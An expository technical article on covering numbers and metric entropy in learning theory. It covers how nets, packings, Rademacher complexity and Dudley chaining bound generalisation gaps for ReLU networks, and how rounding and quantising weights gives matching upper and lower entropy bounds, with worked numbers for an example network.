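# Covering numbers and capacity bounds for neural networks, and the transfer of algebraic-geometry bounds to ReLU networks

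## Covering numbers, dimension and networks as sets of functions

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Mathematicians use it to measure sets for which neither counting points nor computing a volume works well, such as curved surfaces in high-dimensional spaces and collections of functions. Andrei Kolmogorov and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1950s. It is now a standard tool in approximation theory and in statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases.

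A neural network with a fixed layout of units defines a set of functions, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers. Training picks a function from this set that does well on a sample of examples. If the set is very large, some of its functions will match the sample by luck and fail on other examples. Covering numbers measure the size of the set. The logarithm of the covering number, relative to the number of training examples, bounds how far test error (the error on examples not used in training) can exceed training error.

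### Nets, covers and packings

Let V be a set in some space with a distance, and let ε be a positive number. An ε-net of V is a subset of V such that every point of V lies within ε of some point in the subset. The covering number 𝒩(V, ε) is the size of the smallest ε-net, or equivalently the smallest number of balls of radius ε, centred in V, that together contain V. *Covering Number of Real Algebraic Varieties and Beyond* (Zhang and Kileel, 2023) uses this definition for sets in Euclidean space. The same definition applies to sets of functions once we choose a distance between functions.

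The metric entropy of V is log 𝒩(V, ε), with the natural logarithm unless another base appears. In base 2, it is measured in bits. Mao and Xu (2026) explain in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that b bits can label 2^b balls, so the smallest radius at which 2^b balls cover a set is the smallest worst-case error that any b-bit description of its members can achieve.

Upper bounds on a covering number are conceptually easy, since any net will do. Lower bounds are harder, because they have to rule out every possible net, and packings are the usual way round the difficulty. An ε-packing of V is a set of points in V whose pairwise distances all exceed ε, and the packing number M(V, ε) is the size of the largest one. The two numbers bound each other:

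M(V, 2ε) ≤ 𝒩(V, ε) ≤ M(V, ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest ε-packing is also an ε-net, since any point of V farther than ε from all its members could be added to it. The left-hand inequality holds because a ball of radius ε cannot contain two points more than 2ε apart, so a cover needs at least one ball for each point of a 2ε-packing. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) starts its lower bounds for neural networks from the left-hand inequality.

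Some texts let the centres lie outside V. If the centres must lie in V, a subset can have a larger covering number than the set that contains it, though it can never have a larger packing number. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, gives the example of the interval from −ε to ε, which one ball of radius ε centred at 0 covers. Without the point 0, the remaining set needs two balls, because only a ball centred at 0 could cover it alone. The covering number of V at radius ε with centres in V is still at most its covering number at radius ε/2 with centres anywhere. Given a cover of the second kind, we can discard the balls that miss V and replace each remaining centre with a point of V from the same ball. Every other point of V in that ball lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the new centre.

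So the covering number with centres in V at radius ε is at most the covering number with free centres at radius ε/2. The proof in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) depends on this step. It covers a large, easily described class of network functions at half the radius, and from that gets a net contained in the smaller class of functions with limited steepness.

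### Intervals, cubes and dimension

The interval [0, 1] is the simplest case. A ball of radius ε on the line is an interval of length 2ε, so ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ balls are enough to cover [0, 1], where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Fewer are not enough, because ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ evenly spaced points, endpoints included, lie more than 2ε apart, so no ball contains two of them. For ε = 0.01, the covering number is 50.

Now take the cube [0, 1]^k, and measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. Balls are then small cubes of side 2ε. Cutting each side of the big cube as before gives a grid of ⌈1/(2ε)⌉^k balls, and the grid built from the evenly spaced points is a packing of the same size, so the count is exact. Balakrishnan and Xu (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, work the same example for the interval and cube of side two. Taking logarithms,

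log 𝒩([0, 1]^k, ε) = k log⌈1/(2ε)⌉ ≈ k log(1/ε) − k log 2.

With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the covering number is about 10^17 and the entropy is 39. Each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the covering number by 10^k but adds only 2.3k to the entropy, so theorems about covering numbers are nearly always stated in terms of the logarithm.

In Euclidean distance, the corner of a small cube with half-side a is a√k from its centre, so a grid whose cells fit inside round balls of radius ε needs half-side ε/√k, and the number of balls rises to ⌈√k/(2ε)⌉^k. *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) uses a volume argument to show that no other arrangement can avoid the √k. The balls in a cover must together have at least the volume of the cube, and a round ball in many dimensions has very little volume. For the cube [0, 1]^k, this gives an entropy of at least k log(0.24√k/ε),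 which differs from the grid's entropy only by a constant inside the logarithm.

Both distances give entropy that grows like k log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, and this growth rate serves as a definition of dimension. The entropy dimension of V is

lim sup, as ε → 0, of log 𝒩(V, ε) / log(1/ε).

The cube has entropy dimension k under either distance, because the √k and the constants do not affect the limit. A finite set of points has entropy dimension 0.

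The ambient dimension D of a set is the dimension of the space that contains it, while the intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the set. A circle of radius one in a 1,000-dimensional space has D = 1,000 and k = 1, and about π/ε balls of radius ε cover it, the same number as in a plane. For bounded sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities, the entropy dimension equals the intrinsic dimension.

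Dimension describes covering numbers in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a bound on test error uses particular radii. Mao and Xu point out that a long enough interval is harder to encode than a cube. At ε = 0.05, an interval of length 200 needs 2,000 balls and the three-dimensional unit cube only 1,000. At ε = 0.005, the interval needs 20,000 and the cube a million. A bound based only on dimension would get the comparison at ε = 0.05 wrong, so useful bounds must also account for how long or convoluted a set is.

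Many sets of functions have no finite entropy dimension. One example is the set of functions on [0, 1] that start at zero and never have slope steeper than one, where the distance between two functions is their largest vertical gap. If we cut the interval into 1/ε steps and let a function rise or fall by ε on each, we get 2^(1/ε) zigzags, and any two are 2ε apart at the end of the first step where they differ. The entropy therefore grows like 1/ε, and Balakrishnan and Xu find (1/ε)^d for functions of d variables. Both grow far faster than any multiple of log(1/ε). For 1/ε = 1,000, the zigzags alone give an entropy of about 693, compared with about 6 for an interval.

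### Networks and their weights

A ReLU network is a function built by alternating two operations. One multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and adds a vector. The other applies ρ(t) = max(t, 0), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, to each entry, so that negative entries become zero. With L matrices A₁, …, A_L and vectors b₁, …, b_L, the network computes

f(x) = A_L ρ(A_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(A₁x + b₁) … ) + b_{L−1}) + b_L.

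The entries of the matrices and vectors are the weights, or parameters, and P is their total number. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, and the width W is the largest number of units in any layer. No ReLU follows the last matrix, so the output can be negative.

Every numerical comparison uses the same example network. It has 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units and a single output, so L = 10 and W = 100. Each hidden layer has a 100 × 100 matrix and 100 added constants, which makes 10,100 parameters per layer and 90,900 for all nine. The output layer adds 100 weights and one constant, for a total of P = 91,001. This network is tiny by present standards, but a cube with that many dimensions already has entropy of about 356,000 at ε = 0.01, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference.

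Ou and Bölcskei call a setting of the weights a configuration and the function it produces a realisation, and they stress that different configurations can have the same realisation. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 2 and its outgoing weights by ½, since ρ(2t) = 2ρ(t). If a unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights have no effect. Test error depends only on the function, so a cover has to cover the functions. Many proofs nevertheless cover the weights, because a list of 91,001 numbers is easier to handle, and accept that they count some functions more than once.

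### Two ways to measure distance between functions

Calling one network function close to another requires a choice of distance, and the literature uses two kinds.

One kind of distance compares the functions over the whole input domain. Its strictest form is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x, for example over [0, 1]^d. An ε-net under this distance contains, for every network function, a function within ε of it at every input. Ou and Bölcskei work with this distance and with averaged versions of it.

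The other kind looks only at a fixed sample X = (x₁, …, x_m) of m inputs. Each function f becomes its list of outputs (f(x₁), …, f(x_m)), a single point in m-dimensional space, and a class F of functions becomes a set of such points:

F(X) = {(f(x₁), …, f(x_m)) : f in F}.

This is the evaluation set, with the ordinary Euclidean distance. Covering a class of networks therefore means covering a set in Euclidean space, so geometry applies directly. If the networks have several outputs, each list includes all of them, and the ambient dimension D is m times the number of outputs.

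Two functions that differ everywhere by at most ε have output lists within Euclidean distance ε√m of each other, so an ε-cover over the whole domain gives an ε√m-cover of F(X). The factor √m depends on how distance is defined. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, uses the root-mean-square difference, so a radius α there corresponds to a Euclidean radius of α√m.

The reverse implication fails badly. Take networks with one input and two hidden units that compute

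f(x) = ρ(s(x − t)) − ρ(s(x − t) − 1),

a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between t and t + 1/s. Make the ramps steep enough, and any number of them with different starting points t lie at distance 1 from one another, since somewhere one has finished climbing and the next has not begun. If s has no upper limit, the class has an infinite covering number at every radius below ½, although all its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

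On a sample, by contrast, the covering number stays bounded however steep the ramps are. If the m inputs are in increasing order, any ramp narrower than the smallest gap between them has an output list of the form (0, …, 0, v, 1, …, 1), with at most one entry strictly between 0 and 1. For these ramps, F(X) is therefore a chain of m edges of the unit cube, a one-dimensional path in m-dimensional space, and m⌈1/(2ε)⌉ balls cover it. For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.05, that is at most 10,000 balls.

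Working on a sample therefore removes the need to limit the weights. The outputs must still be limited, because otherwise F(X) is unbounded and no finite number of balls can cover it. F(X) also depends on the sample, so a bound meant to hold before the data are seen must hold for every choice of m inputs. MLweb's *Covering numbers, epsilon-nets and packing numbers* calls the largest covering number over all such samples the "uniform covering number".

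For the example network and a sample of a million inputs, F(X) lies in a space of a million dimensions. Yet 91,001 weights determine each of its points, so its intrinsic dimension is at most 91,001. It is tempting to conclude at once that its entropy is about 91,001 · log(1/ε). That inference needs more than a parameter count, and Mao and Xu give a striking example of why, with the three-parameter family

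θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Members of this family come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1]. The rounding cuts the interval into steps numbered n = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and step n receives the fixed number cos(n). Multiplying by θ₂ turns these numbers into angles that advance at unrelated speeds as θ₂ grows, so at some moment their cosines come close to any desired list of values between −1 and 1. The last parameter, θ₁, sets the scale. On a sample of m distinct inputs, the output lists form a collection of surfaces of dimension at most two which wind so densely that they come near every point of m-dimensional space. The part of them inside a cube has entropy dimension m.

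Something must therefore limit how wildly the functions can vary with the parameters. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the case where the function changes at a bounded rate as its P parameters change, and the covering number is then at most about (C/ε)^P for some constant C. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that without bounded ranges, finite precision or a regular map from parameters to functions, the parameter count does not bound description length. ReLU networks can meet the condition in two ways. If the weights are bounded, the function changes at a bounded rate. If they are not, the outputs on any fixed sample are still piecewise polynomial in the weights, with finitely many pieces, and polynomials of limited degree cannot oscillate as the cosines do.

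## How a cover bounds the gap between training and test error

Suppose that examples come from some fixed but unknown probability distribution. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. A loss ℓ(f(x), y), here a number between 0 and 1, measures how bad the output f(x) is when the answer is y. The expected risk of a function f is its average loss over the whole distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the m training examples:

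R(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y),  R_S(f) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

The generalisation gap is R(f) − R_S(f). We can compute the training error R_S(f), so a bound on the gap gives a bound on R(f), the error on new data. A small gap alone does not make f a good function, since a network that gives the same output for every input has almost no gap and can be wrong most of the time.

### Finite classes

If a function f is chosen before the sample is drawn, its losses on the m examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, their average falls short of R(f) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this probability bound equal to δ gives a gap of at most √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is about 0.0015.

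A trained network does not meet this condition, because training picks it for its low loss on the same training data. For example, suppose the class contains a function that is right on every training input and wrong everywhere else. If training picks it, the empirical risk is 0 and the expected risk is close to 1.

The usual approach is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for every function in the class at once. If, with probability 99%, no function in the class has a gap above 0.1, then with at least that probability the trained network's gap is at most 0.1, however the training algorithm used the data. The drawback is that the bound must also hold for functions that training would never find.

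For a class of N functions the bound takes one more line. Each function has a gap of t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²), so the probability that at least one of them does is at most N exp(−2mt²). This step is the union bound. Setting the total equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √((log N + log(1/δ))/(2m)) for every f in the class.

The lecture notes *Generalization* prove the version for gaps in either direction, which has log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

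The bound depends on N only through log N, so it can stay small even for very large classes. *Generalization via Uniform Concentration* (Wu, 2025) applies it to models that store each parameter in b bits. Such a model has at most 2^(bP) settings, so log N is at most 0.693·bP. At 32 bits per parameter, log N is about two million for the example network, and a million training examples give a bound of 1.005. This is just too large to be informative, because the gap can't exceed 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1. At 8 bits per parameter, the bound is 0.50.

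Uniform convergence also shows that minimising the training loss is a sensible thing to do. Let f̂ have the lowest empirical risk in the class and f* the lowest expected risk. Then

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R_S(f̂)] + [R_S(f̂) − R_S(f*)] + [R_S(f*) − R(f*)].

The uniform bound controls the gap in the first bracket, and the second bracket is at most zero. The third involves a function that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds it by about 0.0015.

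### A net in place of an infinite class

With real-valued weights, N is infinite, so the union bound is vacuous. The union bound is also loose, because it counts two nearly identical functions as two separate chances of failure. An ε-net addresses both problems.

Suppose that the loss is λ-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of u in the output changes the loss by at most λu. Take a smallest ε-net of the class F, with distance measured by the largest difference over all inputs, and apply the finite bound to its members. Any f in F has a member g of the net within ε of it at every input. Replacing f by g therefore changes the expected risk by at most λε, and the empirical risk by at most λε as well. Hence

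R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ 2λε + √((log 𝒩(F, ε) + log(1/δ))/(2m)) for every f in F.

A finer net shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If the entropy grows only like P log(1/ε), as it does for a P-dimensional set, then ε can be as small as 1/√m without enlarging the second term much.

The 0-or-1 error is not a Lipschitz loss, because a tiny change in the output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the standard substitute is the ramp loss. It equals 1 when y·f(x) is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises to some margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 error, so a bound on its expected risk also bounds the error rate on new data. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses a ramp loss for more than two classes.

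The argument requires a net that approximates each function in the class at every input, but the steep ramps of the previous section have no finite net of this kind below radius ½. A net on the sample cannot directly replace it, because two functions can agree on all m training inputs and disagree everywhere else.

### Random signs in place of new data

Symmetrisation removes the unseen inputs from the problem. Imagine a second sample S′ of m fresh examples. The expected risk R(f) is the average of R_S′(f) over all such samples, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, at most the largest value of R_S′(f) − R_S(f). This difference is an average of m terms, each the loss on a new example minus the loss on an old one. The two examples come independently from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing statistically, and a swap flips the sign of the term. We may therefore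 multiply each term by a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or −1 with probability ½ each. Splitting the difference into its two halves leaves twice the quantity

Rad_S(F) = E_σ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σ σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where sup means the least upper bound, in effect the largest value. This is the Rademacher complexity of the class, here computed on its losses. It measures how well the losses on the sample can line up with random signs, and it involves no input outside the sample.

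A class with one function has complexity zero, because the signs average out. If the losses of a class can form any list of zeros and ones, some function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the complexity is ½. Even a class of two constant functions has complexity of order 1/√m, and Wu concludes that no argument based on Rademacher complexity can give a faster rate.

The standard theorem, which Zhang and Kileel use for their networks, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

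R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ 2 Rad_S(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)) for every f in F.

The factor of 3 comes from using McDiarmid's inequality twice. This inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that depends only slightly on each example. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m, so the gap exceeds its mean by more than s = √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ/2. Replacing one example also changes Rad_S by at most 1/m, so the mean of Rad_S exceeds its observed value by more than s with probability at most δ/2. The bound multiplies the complexity by 2, so the second error counts twice and the total is s + 2s = 3s. For a million examples and δ = 0.01, 3s is about 0.005.

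*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) writes out this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It uses the Rademacher complexity averaged over samples. For an uncountable class, the proof also requires the largest gap between training and test error to have a well-defined probability distribution, a condition that textbooks tend to pass over. This holds if the functions vary continuously with their parameters and some countable set of parameter settings comes arbitrarily close to all the others. ReLU networks with a continuous loss satisfy both conditions, with the settings that have rational weights as the countable set.

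### What the bound assumes

The proof makes three assumptions, but none about the shape of the data distribution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a generalisation bound, by definition, to hold for every distribution and every sample size.

The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. Consecutive frames of a video, for instance, are not independent. Sonoda and colleagues single out symmetrisation as a step that fails without independence, because swapping training examples with new ones requires it.

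The loss must be bounded. If it lies between 0 and H instead of 0 and 1, the bound is multiplied by H. Zhang and Kileel work this out for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. When there are c classes and the outputs lie between −t and t, cross-entropy is at most 2t + log c. With ten classes and outputs between −10 and 10, H is about 22.

Finally, the class must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) notes that the basic proof fails if the choice of class depends on the sample, as it does when someone tries several architectures and keeps the best. The fix is to list the candidate classes in advance and take a union bound over them. With 1,000 candidate architectures, each gets a failure probability of δ/1,000, and the last term of the bound rises only from 0.005 to 0.007. Each architecture keeps its own complexity term, whereas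 a bound for one big class containing them all could be very loose.

### Nets at finer and finer scales

The last step is to bound the Rademacher complexity by covering numbers. Let V be the set of loss lists (ℓ(f(x₁), y₁), …, ℓ(f(x_m), y_m)), one for each f in F, which lies in the cube [0, 1]^m. The formulas are simplest in root-mean-square distance, so we write N(τ) for 𝒩(V, τ√m), the smallest number of balls of root-mean-square radius τ needed to cover V.

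For a finite set of N lists of root-mean-square size at most r, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by r√(2 log N/m). A single net at radius τ then gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ τ + √(2 log N(τ)/m),

where the first term is the cost of moving each list to the nearest member of the net. All the members can have size close to 1, so Massart's lemma applies with r = 1 however fine the net is.

Richard Dudley's method, which goes back to work on Gaussian processes in 1967, uses nets at radii ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For a list v, let v_j be the nearest member of the net at radius 2^−j, and let v₀ be the zero list. Then v is a chain of corrections,

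v = (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_J − v_{J−1}) + (v − v_J).

The j-th correction has size at most 2^−j + 2^−(j−1) = 3·2^−j, and there are at most N(2^−j)² different ones. By Massart's lemma its contribution is at most 6·2^−j √(log N(2^−j)/m). Fine nets have many members, but their corrections are small, and Wu identifies this as the reason chaining does better than one net. The sum over j is at most an integral, and the result is Dudley's entropy integral:

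Rad_S(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√m) ∫ from α to ½ of √log N(τ) dτ, for any α between 0 and ½.

Many papers use Euclidean distance instead of root-mean-square distance. Substituting ε = τ√m turns the factor 12/√m into 12/m and stretches the range of integration by a factor of √m, so Bartlett and colleagues, like Zhang and Kileel, integrate up to √m. The two conventions are easy to mix up. With a million examples, putting 1/m in front of an integral over root-mean-square radii makes the bound 1,000 times too small.

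Dudley's integral improves most on a single net for classes too large to have a finite entropy dimension. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* compares the two when log N(τ) grows like (1/τ)^p. A single net gives a complexity of order m^(−1/(p+2)). The integral gives m^(−1/2) for p below 2, the same up to logarithmic factors at p = 2, and m^(−1/p) for p above 2. Functions on [0, 1] with slope at most one have p = 1, so for a million examples the orders are 0.01 with a single net and 0.001 with the integral. For p of 2 or more, the integral diverges at zero, so its lower limit must be a positive α.

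### From entropy to a gap

Now suppose that V behaves like a bounded set of dimension P, so that log N(τ) ≤ P log(A/τ) for some constant A of at least 1. The integral converges at zero, so we can take α = 0. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of log(A/τ) for τ between 0 and ½ is 1 + log(2A). Therefore

∫ from 0 to ½ of √(P log(A/τ)) dτ ≤ ½ √(P(1 + log 2A)),

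and with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ 12 √(P(1 + log 2A)/m) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

Chaining bounds the gap by √(P log A/m), up to constants. A single net at radius 1/√m gives √(P log(A√m)/m), so for these classes chaining only reduces log A + ½ log m to log A inside the square root.

Covering arguments are much less sensitive to the slope of the loss than the contraction lemma, the other common tool. If the loss has slope at most λ, multiplying the radius of a net for the network outputs by λ gives a net for the losses, so λA replaces A. A ramp loss with margin 0.01 has slope 100, which adds only 4.6 to log A. The contraction lemma multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the network outputs by λ, here 100.

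For the example network, P = 91,001 and m is a million, so √(P/m) is 0.30. In Zhang and Kileel's results for deep networks, log A grows like L log W, which is 10 × 4.6 = 46 here (their full expression has further terms that would raise it). The square root of 46 is 6.8, so √(P log A/m) is about 2.0, twice the largest possible gap. With the constant 12 and the small corrections to log A, the bound is 25. The confidence term adds only 0.005.

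The constants also reverse the ranking of the two methods, so a single net gives a smaller bound than the integral. At radius 0.001, the single-net bound for the same network is 6.2. With log A = 46, the integral would give the smaller bound only when m exceeded about 10^700. For a class of finite dimension, the integral's advantage is a simpler formula.

The bound falls below 1 at about 630 million examples, but without the constant 12 it would do so at about 4.2 million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds are often vacuous for overparameterised networks, but the bound for the example network is vacuous even though there are eleven training examples for every parameter. Halving log A, halving P or doubling the number of examples would each lower the bound by a factor of only 1.4.

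## Covering a ReLU network by rounding its weights

The bounds on the generalisation gap so far took the entropy of a network class as given. When the weights are bounded, we can estimate it with an elementary argument. We round every weight to a grid, show that this hardly changes the function, and count the networks whose weights lie on the grid. These finitely many networks form a net for the whole class.

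Let every weight lie between −B and B, with B ≥ 1, and let the inputs lie in [0, 1]^d with d at most W. The distance between two functions is their largest difference over all inputs.

### How far a small change in the weights can travel

Suppose two networks have the same layout and their corresponding weights differ by at most η. To compare their outputs, we need to know how large the values inside a network can get and how fast the difference between the two networks' values can grow from layer to layer.

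Each unit computes a weighted sum of at most W numbers and adds a constant, where the weights and the constant have absolute value at most B. If a layer's inputs have absolute value at most M, with M ≥ 1, its outputs have absolute value at most (W+1)BM, since the ReLU never increases a number's absolute value. The network's inputs have absolute value at most 1, so the numbers after ℓ layers have absolute value at most ((W+1)B)^ℓ.

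Now let e_ℓ be the largest difference between the two networks after ℓ layers. Layer ℓ multiplies the existing difference by at most WB and adds a new one, because its own weights differ too:

e_ℓ ≤ WB · e_{ℓ−1} + η (W+1)^ℓ B^{ℓ−1}.

The later layers amplify each new difference, and by the time it reaches the output it is at most (W+1)^L B^{L−1} η. Adding up the L layers gives the perturbation bound that Ou and Bölcskei use:

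|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ L (W+1)^L B^{L−1} η for every x in [0, 1]^d.

For the example network with B = 1, the factor in front of η is about 1.1 × 10^21. The network nearly attains this factor when every matrix entry is 1, every added constant is 0 and every input is 1. Each unit in the first layer then outputs 100, each unit in the second outputs 10,000, and the last layer outputs 10^20. Lowering every matrix entry by a tiny η multiplies the output by (1 − η)^10, which lowers it by about 10^21 η.

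Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, bound the norm of each layer, which is roughly how much the layer can stretch its input, by some r ≥ 1. Their factor is of order WL²r^{L−1}, and they construct networks whose outputs differ by about Lr^{L−1}η, so the growth is exponential in depth whenever r exceeds 1. Even when the weights are small, r can be large, since a 100 × 100 matrix with entries of at most 1 in absolute value can have norm 100.

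### Counting the rounded networks

Rounding each weight towards zero to a multiple of 2^−b moves it by at most 2^−b and keeps it between −B and B. If b is large enough that L(W+1)^L B^{L−1} 2^−b ≤ ε, the networks with rounded weights form an ε-net. Each rounded weight has at most 2^(b+1)B + 1 possible values, so the entropy in bits is at most P log₂(2^(b+1)B + 1).

For the example network with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the condition holds for b ≥ 77. At b = 77, each weight has about 2^78 possible values, so specifying one element of the net takes 91,001 × 78 ≈ 7.1 million bits, and the natural logarithm of the net's size is about 4.9 million. With a loss of slope 1 and a million examples, the single-net bound of the previous section then limits the gap to 1.59, compared with 1.005 for the same network with 32-bit weights. The bound is larger because the worst-case amplification requires a much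 finer grid than computers normally use to store weights.

Ou and Bölcskei state the result for all networks of width at most W and depth at most L. For every ε below ½,

log 𝒩(ε) ≤ 30 W²L log((W+1)^L B^L / ε).

The inequality holds in any base, and also when the distance is an average of |f − g|^p over the cube instead of the maximum. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber had already proved a version for weights of at most 1. For the example network, the formula gives 220 million bits. Without the constant 30, it would give 7.3 million, which is close to the direct count. The constant is the product of a factor of 5 from counting every layout instead of one, a factor of 3 from simplifying the number of bits per weight, and a factor of 2 from absorbing the L that stood in front of (W+1)^L. For a single network with a known layout, the direct count is the better bound.

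Depth increases the entropy bound both by adding weights and by requiring greater precision in each weight, since an error in an early layer passes through more layers that amplify it. In the example, the logarithm is 73.2 bits, of which 66.6 come from (W+1)^L and 6.6 from the accuracy ε. Doubling the depth to 20 layers raises the bound from 7.3 million to 28 million bits. At a fixed accuracy, the bound grows like W²L² log(WB).

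For a fixed network, log(1/ε) dominates as ε goes to zero, so the direct count shows that the entropy dimension is at most P. In the example network, the accuracy contributes as many bits as the depth only once ε is as small as about 10^−20, so the parameter count alone does not predict entropy well at any radius that matters for test error.

### A matching lower bound

The second factor of L might be an artefact of a crude proof, since rounding treats every weight as if its error would be amplified as much as possible. Ou and Bölcskei show that it is not. If W and L are at least 60, then

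log 𝒩(ε) ≥ c W²L log((W+1)^L B^L / ε)

for an absolute constant c > 0. For this class of networks and this distance, no cover improves on rounding by more than a constant factor.

The proof builds a large packing from networks that depend on only one input, and it measures distance by the average of |f − g| over [0, 1]. This average never exceeds the maximum, so a packing in the averaged distance is also a packing in the original distance.

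Consider functions that start at 0, are linear between the points 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and take one of the heights 0, E/q, 2E/q, …, E at each point after the first. There are (q+1)^N of them. Any two different functions agree up to one of these points, and over the next interval the gap between them grows linearly from 0 to at least E/q. The average distance between them is therefore at least the area of the triangle this forms, E/(2qN). Choosing q so that this area just exceeds 2ε gives a packing whose entropy is at least N log(E/(8εN)).

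It remains to show that networks can produce these functions with N and E both large. A network of width 20u and depth 30v can produce any such function with u²v breakpoints, using weights of at most 1, as long as the height E is small. The number of breakpoints is therefore proportional to W²L, the number of weights. Another 30v layers then magnify the function. In each of these layers, half the units can carry copies of the function's positive part and half can carry copies of its negative part, and the next layer adds the copies up. With weights of size B, each extra layer multiplies the height by 10uB, so log E ends up of order L log(WB). Depth therefore also enters the lower bound twice, because some layers add breakpoints and others add height.

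The constant c is about 1/92,000,000. The example network has only ten layers, too few for the theorem to apply. For a network of width 100 with 60 layers, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem's lower bound is less than 3 bits. An intermediate line of the proof gives about 2,500 bits, and counting the rounded networks directly gives about 250 million. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants for convenience and say that they could be improved. The theorem establishes how the entropy grows with width, depth, weight size and accuracy, but leaves its size for a particular network very uncertain.

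The packing also relies on functions with enormous outputs, whose heights reach at least 10^32 in the 60-layer case. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish most of these functions from one another, so the theorem does not rule out a much smaller cover of the losses.

### Sparse and quantised networks

Many networks have weights that are exactly zero, and rounding towards zero leaves them at zero. A cover therefore only needs to record which weights are nonzero and round those. Suppose that 9,100 of the example network's 91,001 weights are nonzero. Recording their positions takes about 43,000 bits and their rounded values about 710,000, for a total of 0.75 million bits instead of 7.1 million. Ou and Bölcskei prove the general version. If at most s weights are nonzero, the entropy is at most a constant times

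min(s, W²L) · log((W+1)^L B^L / ε).

Their lower bound has the same form, except that the smaller of W and √(s/L) replaces W inside the logarithm. The two bounds can therefore differ by a logarithmic factor.

Quantised networks have weights that can take only finitely many values. Let the weights be multiples of 2^−b smaller than 2^(a+1) in size, so that each takes roughly a + b bits to store. Up to constants, the entropy is

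W²L · min(a + b, log((W+1)^L 2^(aL) / ε)).

At a coarse radius the second term is smaller, and the class has the same entropy as one with real weights. Below a critical radius the first term is smaller, and the entropy stops growing because the quantised networks form a finite set that covers itself. For the example network with a = 1 and b = 30, the critical radius is about 5 × 10^13. Quantisation therefore limits the entropy at every radius of practical interest, and counting the stored networks is better than rounding them further.

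The proof of the lower bound for quantised networks uses the fact that extra layers can make up for coarse weights. A network 16 times as wide and k + 2 times as deep can exactly reproduce any network whose weights have k times as many binary digits. The proof requires widths and depths of at least 960, so it does not cover the example network.

### What one class can approximate

Covering numbers also limit how well one class of functions can approximate another. Suppose that every function in a class G lies within ε of some function in a class F. Then

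𝒩(ε, F) ≥ 𝒩(4ε, G).

To see this, take a smallest ε-net of F. Every function in G lies within 2ε of some member of the net. By the earlier comparison of packings and covers, the net therefore has at least as many members as a largest 4ε-packing of G, and hence at least 𝒩(4ε, G).

Consider ReLU networks of width W and depth L with real weights of magnitude at most B. Ou and Bölcskei find that approximating every such network to within κ, using networks of the same width and depth whose weights come from a finite list of values, takes at least a constant times log((W+1)^L B^L / κ) bits per weight when W and L are at least 60 and κ is below ⅛. Rounding each weight separately achieves this bound up to a constant factor. Choosing all the quantised weights jointly can do better on particular networks, but in the worst case it also needs a number of bits per weight proportional to depth. Shallower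 networks need fewer bits per weight. Gonon and colleagues consider networks with n nonzero weights, whose depth grows like a power of log n and whose weights grow like a power of n. They show that uniform rounding, with a number of bits per weight that grows like a power of log n, preserves the rate at which these networks approximate a function class as n increases.

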